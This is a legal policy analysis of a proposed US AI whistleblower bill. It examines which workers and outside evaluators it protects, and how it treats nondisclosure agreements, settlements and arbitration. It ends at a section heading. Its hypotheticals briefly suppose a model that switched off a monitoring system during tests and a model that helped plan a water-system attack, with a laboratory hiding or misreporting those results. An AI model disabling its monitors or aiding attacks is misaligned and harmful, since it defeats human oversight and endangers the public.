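### Managers, volunteers and other doubtful cases

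A worker probably could not sue the manager who ended the contract. The list in section 2(8) includes "any officer" and "employee", but everyone on it must be a person who "pays" the worker, and managers seldom pay their staff themselves. A procedural clause requires notice to "each person named in the complaint, including the employer", which implies that a complaint may name others, but the requirement to pay is much clearer. A federal judge refused to hold executives personally liable even under the looser wording of the False Claims Act, according to PilieroMazza's *Contractor Execs Not Subject to Individual Whistleblower FCA Claims, Says Federal Judge*. The company would still be liable for what its managers did. Gitau and colleagues think company liability alone is too weak a deterrent at a rich company, and propose fines of up to $10,000 for individuals as well as criminal penalties.

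Volunteers and interns fall outside the bill if they are unpaid. A stipend would probably bring them under it, and free housing or computing credits might too if given in return for work. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* advises against excluding volunteers because people who test models without pay may be among the first to notice a danger. It praises an early draft of the California law for covering unpaid advisers.

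People who receive only shares are in a better position, because "compensation" is a broader term than "wages" and easily covers shares given for work. But a court would still have to decide whether lost shares count as back pay. Gitau and colleagues cite a recent case, Shah v. Skillz, in which a court held that stock options were not wages. An early adviser with equity and no salary could therefore have a good claim but an uncertain remedy. Someone who bought shares as an investor has no claim, because they did no work.

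It is less clear whether the bill covers board members. Outside directors supervise a company rather than take its orders, so they are not usually its employees, and few would call themselves contractors. A director who receives fees or shares for the work could still rely on the open-ended word "includes" in the definition of a covered individual. An unpaid director of a charity could not satisfy section 2(8) in any case.

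Job applicants probably have no claim under the bill. A landfill manager who had reported environmental violations applied for the same job with the company that took over the site, and was turned down. The Sixth Circuit held that the False Claims Act did not protect him, even though it had been expanded to cover an "employee, contractor, or agent," according to Crowell & Moring's *Job Applicants Not Protected by FCA Whistleblower Protections, Says 6th Circuit* (2014). A freelancer bidding for a first contract with a new laboratory would face the same problem. A freelancer bidding again to a former client has a stronger case, because the bill covers former contractors.

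Federal and state government bodies are probably exempt, because courts ordinarily presume that "person" does not include a sovereign government unless Congress indicates otherwise. A county hospital's exemption is less certain, since courts often treat local governments as persons. Federal employees have their own whistleblower law. A tester working directly for a federal agency may have to rely on a separate statute for contractors' staff. Congress extended that statute in 2016 to people who provide personal services under contract.

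### What employers' lawyers object to

Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, told clients in June 2025 that the bill would apply to "just about any AI system". It warned of complaints about allegedly biased algorithms, inadequate safeguards and "other subjective concerns". The firm said companies would need to train managers and preserve internal messages in case of a dispute, and suggested that industry groups comment on the bill's scope, especially if it could cover every employer that uses AI tools.

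Supporters reply that the bill requires very little of those employers. Bullock and Arnold point out that it imposes no safety procedures and does not stop anyone from selling a product or deploying a model. A company complies by not retaliating. Gantt considers the bill's breadth an advantage and gives the example of an employee who reports that a chatbot is contributing to psychotic episodes. California's law would probably not treat this as a "catastrophic risk", which requires a threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Under the federal bill, it could count as a danger to public health.

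The supporters are right about the bill's duties, but a company that obeys the law may still have to defend itself. A clinic that dismisses an underperforming receptionist three weeks after she complains about its scheduling software might have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. She would first have to show that she reasonably believed her complaint concerned something the bill covers, which should eliminate many weak claims. Hospitals already face much of this risk, since K&L Gates lists several existing laws that may protect staff who report faulty AI tools. Exempting employers below a minimum size would spare small firms the expense, but it could also exempt a start-up with a dozen employees and a dangerous model.

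## Outside evaluators and others paid by another organisation

The bill's definition of an employer depends on who pays the worker, but some of the people who know most about a laboratory's models are paid by another organisation. They include independent evaluators who test models before release, agency staff, and workers at data vendors. The bill would generally protect these people from retaliation by the organisation that pays them, but probably not from retaliation by the laboratory, which often has a stronger reason to retaliate.

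### A tester whose results the laboratory misreports

Suppose a researcher works for a charity that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A laboratory gives the charity three weeks' access to an unreleased model under a written agreement but does not pay for the work. (Evaluators often work through unpaid partnerships like this, according to Gitau and colleagues.) The researcher gets the model to help plan an attack on a water system in 9 of 40 attempts. The laboratory then tells a federal agency that outside testers found no serious risk, and she reports this to a congressional committee.

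The researcher is a covered individual because she is an employee, and the definition in section 2(6) covers "an employee" without specifying whose. Gitau and colleagues think that definition leaves her out in relation to the laboratory, but her difficulty comes from the definition of an employer in section 2(8).

The charity pays her, so section 3(a) forbids it to punish her for the report. This applies even though she reported another organisation, because an "AI violation" need not be committed by the person's own employer. Knowingly misleading a federal agency is generally a crime, so she could reasonably believe that the laboratory had broken federal law. The protection matters because the charity depends on laboratories for access to their models, and its director may be tempted to get rid of someone who has reported one of them to Congress.

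The laboratory could close the researcher's account, exclude her from the next project, or tell the charity it will get no more models while she works there. To hold the laboratory liable, she would have to show that it is an employer under section 2(8), but it pays her nothing. Any fee it paid the charity would go to the charity, not to her.

Like the engineer whom a second laboratory refuses to hire, she could argue that section 3(a), read literally, protects more than an employer's own workers. On that reading, the words "directly or indirectly" would cover pressure applied through the charity. The argument fits her case better than the engineer's, because she already has a job whose terms the laboratory can damage. But section 2(8) ties the payment to work done for the payer, so a court would probably still find that the laboratory is not her employer.

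If the charity gave in and dismissed her, she could sue it. The charity could not easily defend itself by blaming the laboratory's demand, because her report prompted the demand and so contributed to the dismissal. A small charity might then owe double back pay, while the laboratory that wanted her gone owed nothing. If the laboratory instead ended the whole partnership, the charity might have to lay off the entire team, and it would have good evidence that it dismissed her for lack of work. The charity would have no claim under the bill, which protects only individuals.

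Many testers would raise the problem with the laboratory first, but the bill may not protect that report. Section 3(a)(3) covers reports to a supervisor "at the employer of the covered individual", or to someone else at that employer with authority to act. If the researcher e-mailed the laboratory's head of safety and the charity dismissed her for upsetting a partner, the e-mail would probably not count as a protected report, because the head of safety works for a different organisation. She would be safer telling her own supervisor at the charity and then going to an agency or Congress.

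### Agency staff and data workers

A worker whom a staffing agency sends to a laboratory has a better argument for coverage than the researcher. She does her work for the laboratory, follows its instructions and may work in its offices. The only element of section 2(8) she lacks is pay from the laboratory, since the agency pays her. A court might accept that the agency does so on the laboratory's behalf, particularly if the laboratory sets her rate and reimburses the agency.

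If the court did not accept this, the laboratory could end her assignment because of a report without breaking the law. The agency might keep employing her but have no other work to offer. It would also be unclear whether the bill protected her internal reports, because her daily supervisor works for the laboratory. The agency could also deny being her employer because she provides her work to the laboratory, not the agency. A court would be unlikely to accept that argument, since it would leave her with no employer under the bill.

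Data workers often work for a laboratory through another company. Wired reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, which supplied people to evaluate Google's AI products, had laid off more than 200 of them during a dispute over pay and working conditions. Two workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers who organise, that they had lost their jobs unfairly. Google responded that the workers were employees of GlobalLogic or its subcontractors.

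Under the AI bill, that answer would probably protect Google, while GlobalLogic or the subcontractor that paid a worker would be an employer. The workers' complaints were about labour rights, not dangerous AI, but they might still qualify under the bill's broad definition of an AI violation. A rater who told a federal agency that a chatbot was giving out dangerous medical advice would have a clearer case against the vendor. Data workers outside the United States may have no claim against anyone, because courts presume that an American statute does not apply abroad unless Congress indicates otherwise.

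### Lawson v. FMR

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar division between employer and client in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014). Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that managed the Fidelity mutual funds, which pool investors' money. The funds counted as public companies but had no employees. Lawson, a senior finance director, said her employer drove her out after she objected that its accounts overstated the cost of running the funds, which could have raised the fees investors paid. Zang, who managed several funds, said his employer fired him for pointing out errors in a draft filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

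They sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which forbids a public company, or any "officer, employee, contractor, subcontractor, or agent of such company", to retaliate against "an employee". The management companies admitted that they were contractors of the funds, but argued that "an employee" meant an employee of the public company, so a contractor could lawfully punish its own staff. A federal appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed.

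Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that when a law forbids a contractor to dismiss "an employee", the ordinary meaning is the contractor's own employee. Congress had written "of such company" where it meant the public company, and it had not added those words after "employee". The forbidden acts, such as demotion and suspension, are things employers do to their own staff. The remedies also supported this reading, because a contractor usually can't reinstate someone at another company and usually doesn't owe that person back pay.

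Ginsburg also relied on the history of Sarbanes-Oxley, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed in a fraud that its outside accountants had helped to conceal. The narrower reading would have left those accountants' staff unprotected. It would also have excluded the mutual fund industry, whose advisers managed $14.7 trillion, because the only people able to report fraud at a fund work for its managers. The Labor Department already interpreted the airline statute of 2000, on which Congress had modelled Sarbanes-Oxley, as covering contractors' employees.

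Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Anthony Kennedy and Samuel Alito, according to SCOTUSblog's *Lawson v. FMR LLC*. She argued that Congress mentioned contractors so that a public company could not evade the law by hiring one to punish its employees. She objected that the majority's reading would let a babysitter sue a parent who happened to work for a public company. Ginsburg, writing for the majority, conceded that the wording literally covered household staff, but doubted that many of them would discover fraud. She also thought that a public company that hired an outsider to announce retaliatory dismissals would be liable even if the law did not mention contractors.

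The case made the outside firm liable for retaliating against its own employees, but it did not settle whether a client that retaliates, or presses the firm to do so, is liable too. The Fidelity funds were not defendants, and nobody accused them of doing anything to Lawson or Zang. Yet Ginsburg's examples from the Enron scandal mostly concerned pressure from a client. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen took a partner off its Enron team after Enron complained about his questions. The brokerage UBS PaineWebber fired a broker within hours of a complaint from Enron, because he had advised Enron employees to sell their shares.

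Gitau and colleagues call the concern in Lawson "directly analogous" to the evaluator problem. The analogy applies to the part of the problem that the AI bill already solves, because the charity that employs the researcher counts as an employer under section 2(8). Lawson probably weakens the researcher's case against the laboratory. Ginsburg inferred from Sarbanes-Oxley's references to supervisors, reinstatement and back pay that Congress was thinking of retaliation by the whistleblower's own employer, and the AI bill contains all three. The researcher could quote Ginsburg's remark that nothing in Sarbanes-Oxley limits protection to the employees of "a designated employer", but Ginsburg was explaining why a contractor's own staff were covered.

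### What federal contractor law already covers

Some workers at AI companies already have federal whistleblower protection because their employer does business with the government. Section 4712 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code applies to contracts and grants from civilian agencies, and section 4701 of Title 10 applies to those from the Defense Department and NASA. Both protect employees of contractors, including laboratories that sell models to federal agencies, and employees of subcontractors and grant recipients.

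The contractor laws protect reports of gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, and legal violations if they concern federal contracts, grants or funds. They also protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", a phrase that doesn't mention a contract. An engineer at a laboratory with one federal contract could therefore argue that the law covers a danger from any of the laboratory's models, though a court might require some link to the government's work. Unlike under the AI bill, the engineer would not have to show that the laboratory had failed to respond appropriately. But the contractor laws don't list dangers to national security, so a report about stolen model weights would need to fit another category.

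A worker may report to Congress, an inspector general (an official who investigates misconduct at an agency), the Government Accountability Office, a federal employee who oversees the contract, law enforcement, a court or a grand jury. Reports to someone at a contractor who is responsible for handling misconduct also count. The worker has three years to complain to the inspector general about retaliation, compared with 90 days to complain to the Labor Department under the AI bill. If the agency denies relief or does not act within 210 days, the worker can sue in federal court. The agency can order reinstatement and back pay, but the laws do not double the back pay.

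These laws might also help an outside evaluator against a laboratory. Suppose the laboratory has a federal contract and hires the researcher's charity as a subcontractor to test the model. Section 4712 forbids discrimination against "an employee of a contractor, subcontractor" or grantee, and does not specify who must have discriminated. The agency can order the contractor "concerned" to undo the reprisal. The researcher could argue that the laboratory is the contractor concerned and must reopen her account. Her report to the laboratory's head of safety might be protected too, because the law refers to an official "of the contractor, subcontractor" or similar body and does not require that official to work for her employer. A court might still apply the law only to her own employer, and the law would not help her if neither organisation had federal money.

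Each law bans waivers of its rights and remedies by any "agreement, policy, form, or condition of employment". The wording closely resembles section 3(c) of the AI bill but does not mention arbitration. Both laws exclude the intelligence agencies. They also exclude reports by employees of those agencies' contractors if the report relates to intelligence activities or the worker learned the information while providing services to an intelligence agency. An engineer who discovers a dangerous fault while installing a model for the National Security Agency therefore can't rely on either law.

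### The 2026 bill on federal contractors

Congress may soon widen these laws. The Senate passed S. 4631, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026, by unanimous consent on 21 May, and the text is in the Congressional Record (2026). The House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, without opposition on 20 July, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *House Passes Strong Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors* (2026).

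The House scheduled a vote on an amended S. 4631 for 30 November, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Monday to Vote on Whistleblower, Transplant and Boxing Bills* (2026). The bill won the voice vote that day, but Glenn Grothman of Wisconsin, who had moved it, then objected that too few members were present. The House postponed the recorded vote, Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reported. If the House passes the amended bill, the Senate must accept the changes before the bill can go to the President. The contractors' bill faces the same 3 January deadline as the AI bill.

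Both versions replace "employee" with "protected individual", a term that includes the contractor or grantee organisation itself. The researcher's charity could then claim protection itself if it had a federal grant. Both versions also protect someone who refuses an order that would break a law related to a federal contract or grant. The AI bill lacks this protection, which Gitau and colleagues want to add. The ban on waivers would expressly cover arbitration agreements that workers sign before any dispute.

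The contractors' bill would protect former employees less than the AI bill would, because it covers them only if they made their report before leaving. It would not cover Debbi Potts, the campus director who complained seven months after resigning.

The Senate's text deletes the exclusions for intelligence work, while the U.S. House of Representatives' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026), the July text of H.R. 5578, keeps them. The National Whistleblower Center's announcement says both bills end the exclusion, but only the Senate's does. The difference could matter a good deal at laboratories that supply intelligence agencies.

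The most useful idea for outside evaluators in the contractors' bill may be its rule about pressure from a client. Federal officials sometimes ask a contractor to punish a whistleblower, much as the laboratory in the example might ask the charity. Current law forbids the contractor to comply unless the request is a mandatory order that the official has authority to give. Both versions of the bill remove this exception and state that no executive branch official has authority to request a reprisal. They also let agencies propose discipline for an official who requests one.

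### Covering anyone who has access under a written agreement

In July 2026, Gitau and colleagues proposed a broader change in an analysis for two AI safety groups, the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA). They would replace the term "covered individual" with "covered person" and include anyone an employer has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. They would also expand the meaning of "employer" in section 3 to include an entity that can influence the person's work for the developer under a written contract, whether or not it pays that person. Someone for whom filing a complaint with the Labor Department is unsuitable could go directly to federal court.

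The researcher would clearly be a covered person, because the laboratory gave her access under its agreement with the charity and the proposed wording doesn't require her to have signed the agreement herself. The laboratory could influence her work under that agreement, so it would probably count as an employer. If it did, her e-mail to its head of safety could count as a protected internal report. Many agency staff and data workers would benefit too, although a rater who sees only a public chatbot's answers might not have access to anything non-public.

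The proposal would still need to revise which acts are forbidden. Section 3(a) refers to the terms of "employment" and of work as an independent contractor, but an unpaid evaluator has neither relationship with the laboratory. If the laboratory closed her account, it could argue that it had changed only the terms of her access. Congress could fix this by adding "access" to section 3(a). The remedies also fit badly, because double back pay would not help someone the laboratory never paid. She would need an order restoring her access, or compensation for the harm to her career.

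Gitau and colleagues cite section 4712 as a precedent for their proposal, along with the 2010 amendment that extended Sarbanes-Oxley to public companies' subsidiaries. The amendment's sponsors had complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary. These precedents show that Congress has repeatedly widened a definition that left out useful witnesses, but they offer less support for making a client liable to another organisation's staff. Section 4712 may allow that in some cases, but the 2010 amendment added companies in the same corporate group.

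The proposed definition would also cover many people who are not evaluators. Laboratories often give business customers early access to new models under written agreements. If a laboratory did this for 40 customers with 50 users each, the definition would cover 2,000 more people. It could also cover a journalist who tried a model before release under a written embargo, or an investor who received a confidential safety briefing. These people could sue only if they had made a protected report and the laboratory had retaliated because of it. But if a laboratory ended a customer's trial shortly after one of the customer's employees complained to a regulator, it might have to prove that it would have ended the trial anyway.

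That would add to laboratories' legal fees and record-keeping. Laboratories also need to be able to suspend an outsider quickly, for instance when someone shares a password or appears to be copying a model. A laboratory with good security logs could usually justify a suspension later, though a cautious one might hesitate when it most needed to act.

Experience with Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that the AI bill is unlikely to produce many weak claims. In *Supreme Court Allows Employees of Private Contractors to Bring Sarbanes-Oxley Whistleblower Retaliation*, Knott thought Lawson could lead to suits by outside lawyers, accountants, cleaning services and others. Business groups had given the Court similar warnings. Ginsburg replied that the Labor Department had treated contractors' employees as protected for almost a decade, and that nobody had identified a claim by one of them that was unrelated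 to shareholder fraud. The comparison is imperfect because the AI bill covers many more subjects than fraud.

The more serious objection is that laboratories often grant outside access voluntarily. If every outside tester could sue, a laboratory might admit fewer groups, shorten the tests or do more testing with its own staff. The public could then learn less about dangerous models, even though the remaining testers had better legal protection. A laboratory could not easily avoid the law by giving access without a written agreement, because it would lose the confidentiality terms that protect its secrets, but it could refuse access altogether. A law requiring independent testing would prevent such refusals, but it would burden laboratories much more than a ban on retaliation.

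A narrower amendment would keep most of the benefit. Congress could cover people who receive access to test, audit or evaluate a system for safety or security, which would leave out ordinary customers, journalists and investors. It could bar laboratories from withdrawing that access because of a protected report. It could also bar anyone from asking an employer to retaliate, as the contractors' bill would. That would cover the laboratory's demand that the charity remove the researcher. Laboratories could still decline to renew a partnership for ordinary reasons, and they would have less reason to turn evaluators away.

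## What the ban on waivers does to nondisclosure agreements and releases

Many of the people the bill covers have promised in writing to keep their employer's secrets, and some have promised not to sue. Section 3(c) limits how an employer can use those promises. It does not name nondisclosure agreements or releases, so its effect on them depends on how a court reads a few general words.

### The words of section 3(c)

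The ban on waivers in the U.S. Senate text covers the "rights and remedies provided for in this section", meaning section 3. These are the right not to suffer retaliation for a protected report, the right to complain to the Labor Department and then sue, and remedies such as double back pay. The ban does not cover rights from other laws or from the worker's own contract, so an engineer leaving an AI laboratory could still, for example, sign away a claim to a disputed bonus.

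These rights and remedies may not be "waived or altered" by an agreement. A promise never to sue under the Act would waive a right. The word "altered" extends the ban to agreements that leave a right in place but weaken it, such as a clause that cuts the time for suing from six years to six months or requires a worker to get the company's permission before contacting a regulator.

The ban applies to "any contract, agreement, policy form, or condition of employment", including conditions of work as an independent contractor. The laws on federal contractors have a comma between "policy" and "form". Its absence here makes little difference, because a rule in a staff handbook that nobody signs would be a condition of employment anyway. The word "any" matters more, because it makes no distinction between a contract that a worker signs on the first day and one that ends a lawsuit.

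Suppose an engineer joining a laboratory signs one promise never to sue it for retaliation and another never to reveal test results to outsiders. She later tells a federal agency that the laboratory hid tests in which its model switched off a monitoring system, and the laboratory fires her for it.

The promise not to sue would fail, because it waives a right in section 3. The laboratory also could not defend the dismissal by saying that she broke the nondisclosure agreement, because she broke it only by making a protected report. But the agreement would remain valid for other disclosures. If she gave the test results to a newspaper, or described the laboratory's training methods to a competitor, the laboratory could dismiss her and sue her for breach of contract.

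### Why nondisclosure agreements need an inference

The laboratory could object that a nondisclosure agreement is not a waiver, because the engineer promised to keep information secret and did not give up her right to be free from retaliation. Section 3(c) bans waivers of rights but does not expressly void confidentiality agreements.

Section 3(a) gives the employee a right not to be punished for a protected report. If the laboratory could punish her whenever a contract forbade the report, the contract would have removed or at least altered that right. Any employer could then remove this protection from its whole staff by adding a paragraph to its hiring papers.

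Lawyers on both sides of the issue expect this result. Bullock and Arnold think section 3(c) "clearly resolves the NDA issue". Fisher Phillips, which represents employers, tells its clients that the bill would override such agreements and that they may need to revise their templates. Gitau and colleagues reason that because a worker cannot waive rights under the bill, an employer cannot enforce a nondisclosure agreement against someone who makes a protected disclosure. They still want Congress to add an express rule about such agreements, because workers may obey an agreement that no court would enforce.

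"Clearly" is too strong, because the inference is stronger for a dismissal than for a lawsuit. Section 3(a) plainly forbids the laboratory to dismiss the engineer for her report. It does not list lawsuits, so if the laboratory sued her for damages, she would first have to show that the suit was one of the acts it does forbid. If she could not, the laboratory could argue that section 3(c) did not apply because the suit did not affect any right in section 3. A court would probably reject this argument if the protected report was her only breach. Adding a sentence to the Act about enforcing confidentiality agreements would remove the doubt.

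Debbi Potts, the campus director, would have a stronger case than the engineer because her promise not to complain to any government or regulatory agency directly restricted the reports the bill protects. Under the bill, that promise could not take away her protection for a covered report.

### Erhart v. BofI

BofI Federal Bank, in San Diego, brought this kind of lawsuit against one of its auditors, Charles Matthew Erhart. When he joined the bank in 2013, he had to agree not to disclose its confidential information "in any manner whatsoever" without written permission. In January 2015 he contacted the Securities and Exchange Commission because he believed the bank had left information out of its response to a subpoena. In March he took a longer list of concerns to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main regulator. The bank dismissed him in June.

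Erhart sued in October. *The New York Times* reported his lawsuit the next day, and shares in the bank's parent company fell 30 per cent. Within about a week the bank sued him for breaking the confidentiality agreement. Its other claims included conversion (wrongly taking someone's property), disloyalty and computer misuse.

Erhart responded that whistleblower laws protected what he had done. In the Southern District of California's *Erhart v. BofI* (2017), Judge Cynthia Bashant treated this as an argument that enforcing the agreement would violate public policy. She applied a general rule of contract law. A court will not enforce a promise if legislation makes it unenforceable, or if a public policy against enforcing it clearly outweighs the interest in doing so. Bashant used the second half of the rule and did not rely on any ban on waivers. (Sarbanes-Oxley, one of the laws Erhart invoked,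 has had such a ban since 2010, but her opinion does not mention it.)

Bashant recognised substantial interests in the bank's favour, namely the value of letting people make binding contracts and the need to protect trade secrets and customers' privacy. Erhart's files included customers' social security numbers. Bashant weighed these interests against the state and federal laws that encourage workers to report wrongdoing. She also described an earlier California case, Cariveau v. Halferty, in which a securities agent returned an investor's money on condition that the investor kept the matter secret, even from regulators. The investor told the agent's employer, the agent lost the job and sued for breach, and the court refused to enforce the secrecy clause.

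Bashant weighed the interests separately for each thing Erhart had done. The policy of protecting whistleblowers clearly prevailed for his reports to the two agencies, so the bank could not enforce the agreement against those reports. That policy would not protect leaks to the press. The Ninth Circuit had already held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports only to the recipients it lists, which do not include journalists. The bank had not proved that Erhart gave a reporter anything confidential, but Bashant ruled that he would have no whistleblower defence if the bank did prove it. The AI bill's list of recipients also leaves out the press.

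She left the question of Erhart's copying of files to a jury, which heard the case in 2022. According to the Southern District of California's *Erhart v. BofI Holding Inc*, the jury rejected all six of the bank's claims that reached it, including breach of contract. It awarded Erhart $1 million for retaliation and $500,000 for defamation. The Ninth Circuit upheld the award in *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2025). It also approved the use of evidence that the bank had sued Erhart's mother and former girlfriend, because the jury could infer from those lawsuits that the bank was hostile to him. The bank, now called Axos, asked the Supreme Court to overturn the decision, according to Konnath's *Axos Wants Justices To Undo Auditor's $1.5M Retaliation Win* (2025).

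The AI bill would have simplified one part of such a case. If section 3(c) makes a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against a protected report, a judge can apply the first half of the contract rule without weighing competing interests. Bashant noted that California courts void a contract on policy grounds only when the case is "free from doubt", and another state's law might be less favorable to a worker. A federal ban would apply in every state. It could also save time. Erhart waited sixteen months for a ruling that the bank could not enforce the agreement against his reports to the government.

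The bill would have done much less about the rest of the dispute. Erhart would still have needed a trial over the files. He would also have faced a separate lawsuit by the bank's chief executive, Gregory Garrabrants, for copying and passing on documents that contained Garrabrants's personal information. Garrabrants sued for invasion of privacy, receiving stolen property and unauthorised access to computer data. A ban on waiving rights by contract would not have blocked those claims, and Garrabrants probably would not have been an "employer" under the bill, because the bank paid Erhart's salary. Proskauer's *Garrabrants v. Erhart* (2024) reports that a jury awarded Garrabrants $1,502 and the trial judge added more than $1.3 million in attorney's fees. A California appeals court reversed the judgment in 2023 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly.

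### "Lawful act" and the copying of documents

Section 3(a) protects a worker only for a "lawful act". The AI bill does not define this phrase, which also appears in Sarbanes-Oxley (see *Erhart v. BofI Holding Inc*, S.D. Cal. 2020). An employer might argue that a report is unlawful if it breaks a nondisclosure agreement. A court should reject that reading, because it would let employers make reporting unlawful by contract and so defeat section 3(c). The phrase more naturally excludes conduct that the general law forbids, such as breaking into a colleague's account to find evidence.

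Copying documents is a harder case because the worker does something to the employer's property before reporting anything. Bashant found that courts disagreed about it. A federal judge in Virginia thought whistleblower law could not authorise employees to "pilfer a wheelbarrow full" of documents because some might prove useful. In Cafasso, the Ninth Circuit considered an employee who copied nearly eleven gigabytes of files, tens of thousands of pages, after looking only at the file names. The judges did not decide whether public policy can ever excuse copying, but they were sure it could not excuse copying that much.

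Bashant accepted that it sometimes can. Documents help an agency tell a serious report from a weak one, and an employer may destroy them before an investigation starts. She required Erhart to show that taking the files was "reasonably necessary" to support his allegations. He said he had chosen each document because it related to a particular allegation, and had obtained all of them properly through his work. Littler's *Trade Secrets and Whistleblower Disclosures* describes her as asking whether particular documents justified an exception, so a worker may be justified in taking some files but not others.

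Protection also depends on what a worker does with the copies. Erhart had e-mailed his mother a spreadsheet of customers' social security numbers, and he said he wanted her to keep it safe because he feared the bank would destroy evidence. Bashant thought a jury could accept this if his fear was reasonable. She compared two earlier cases. In one, a worker forwarded selected documents to her home e-mail because she feared that colleagues would shred them, and she kept her protection. In the other, a man who had just missed a promotion searched his supervisor's desk and showed a colleague a confidential list ranking employees for layoff. The court held that the law did not protect his conduct.

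The engineer could describe the monitoring tests to the agency from memory at little risk. She would probably meet Bashant's standard if she also sent the twelve-page test report and an e-mail telling staff to leave it out. Copying the whole team's shared drive would probably not meet the standard. Copying the model's weights would probably not meet it either in most cases, because an agency would rarely need them to assess her report, and storing them on a home computer could create the kind of security lapse that the bill encourages workers to report. If the agency can demand documents itself, she could tell it which ones to ask for.

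If the engineer did copy too much, her report could still be a protected act. The laboratory would then argue that it dismissed her for the copying and would have done so even if she had reported nothing. It would need clear and convincing evidence of this, and a written policy might not be enough. BofI relied on its written policies when it said that it had dismissed Erhart for failing to return from medical leave. The Ninth Circuit judges thought the jury could reject this explanation, partly because the bank had not shown that it dismissed other employees who failed to return.

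### The immunity for trade secrets

Federal law already gives some whistleblowers immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law. Section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in 2016, covers anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers anyone who discloses a trade secret in a court document filed under seal. A worker who sues for retaliation over such a report may share the secret with a lawyer and use it in the case, again under seal.

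Employers must give notice of the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors. An employer that omits the notice cannot recover punitive damages or attorney's fees from the worker under the federal trade secrets law, but the agreement remains valid.

The 2016 immunity would not fully protect the engineer. It requires a suspected violation of law, while the AI bill also protects reports of serious dangers that may be legal. It also applies only to liability under trade secret law, and a company can sue for breach of contract instead. None of the eight claims in BofI's countersuit against Erhart was under trade secret law. Section 3(c) would help with a contract claim. But if the engineer reported a danger that broke no law and the laboratory sued her for revealing a trade secret, neither section 3(c) nor the immunity would clearly protect her. She would have to argue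 that the lawsuit was retaliation. Congress could close this gap by extending the immunity to any disclosure that the AI bill protects.

Section 1833(b) does not excuse unlawful access to information. A worker who breaks into a restricted server to find a trade secret remains liable for the break-in even if they send the secret only to the government.

### Settling a claim after the dispute

Read literally, section 3(c) would prevent a worker from settling a retaliation claim, because a settlement is a contract in which the worker gives up the remedies the bill provides. Suppose the engineer's dismissal cost her $200,000 in pay, which the bill would double to $400,000, and the laboratory offers $250,000 to end the case. She may prefer that to years of litigation she could lose, but the laboratory would have no reason to pay if she could take the money and sue anyway.

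The Supreme Court has distinguished between giving up a right in advance and settling an existing claim. In *Alexander v. Gardner-Denver Co* (1974), Harrell Alexander, a Black trainee drill operator, said his employer had dismissed him because of his race. He lost before an arbitrator under his union's contract and then sued under Title VII. The justices unanimously let him sue, holding that workers cannot waive their Title VII rights before a violation occurs, but they accepted that a worker could settle an existing claim. In a footnote, which the U.S. government's *Allied Chemical Corporation v. White* quotes, they told courts to check that the worker's consent to such a settlement was "voluntary and knowing".

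Title VII has no clause like section 3(c), so a court could not simply apply the same rule to the AI bill. The bill's own procedures are better evidence that workers could still settle their claims. It adopts the procedures of the airline statute of 2000, which let a case end through a settlement among the Secretary of Labor, the worker and the employer. Adopting them would make little sense if the ban on waivers prevented all settlements. A memorandum by the U.S. Department of Labor (2011) explains that Sarbanes-Oxley borrowed the same settlement clause, and that the department must approve these settlements because the Secretary is a party to them. Congress had added the ban on waivers to Sarbanes-Oxley the year before the memorandum.

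The department's approval comes with conditions. According to OSHA's *Settling a Whistleblower Case*, a worker may give up further compensation for retaliation that happened before the settlement, but not the right to inform a government agency, testify, or complain about a violation, even one that predates the settlement. OSHA also objects to terms that take away a government reward for whistleblowing, and to releases so vague that the worker cannot tell whom they cover. OSHA (2016) told its staff not to approve any "gag" provision that restricts or discourages protected activity.

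The engineer could therefore accept the $250,000, give up her claim over the dismissal, and still report the laboratory to another agency a month later. If the laboratory then gave her a bad reference because of that report, she would have a new claim. Discrimination law makes a similar distinction. *EEOC v. Cosmair*, discussed in *Legal Developments Affecting Settlement Agreements in Discrimination Cases*, held that a worker cannot waive the right to file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. An employer may still bargain for a release of the worker's own claim.

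Official review lets a worker object to a bad settlement. In *Macktal v. Secretary of Labor*, a whistleblower settled with the contractor Brown & Root for $35,000, of which his lawyers took $20,000. He later asked the Secretary to disapprove the settlement.

But the department would not review every release. Before a newly dismissed worker has complained to anyone, the employer may offer three months' pay for a release of all claims. If the dismissal was retaliation, the claim already exists, and the employer could cite Gardner-Denver to argue that the worker settled it. The worker would answer that section 3(c) bans waivers in "any" agreement, with no exception for those signed after the retaliation.

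The worker has the better argument if the release is an unnegotiated standard form that does not mention retaliation. The employer's case is stronger if the worker had already accused it of retaliation and had a lawyer negotiate the payment. Limiting section 3(c) to agreements made before a dispute would make settlements safer, but it would also let employers use routine exit papers to end claims that workers did not know they had. A better amendment would let a worker release a retaliation claim only in a settlement that the Labor Department or a court approves.

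## Forced arbitration under the bill and under Sarbanes-Oxley

Section 3(c) specifically names agreements that require a worker to arbitrate, mediate or go through a similar process before seeking relief. The general ban on waivers would probably not make such an agreement unenforceable by itself, because American courts enforce promises to arbitrate unless Congress has clearly told them not to.

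### The Federal Arbitration Act's default

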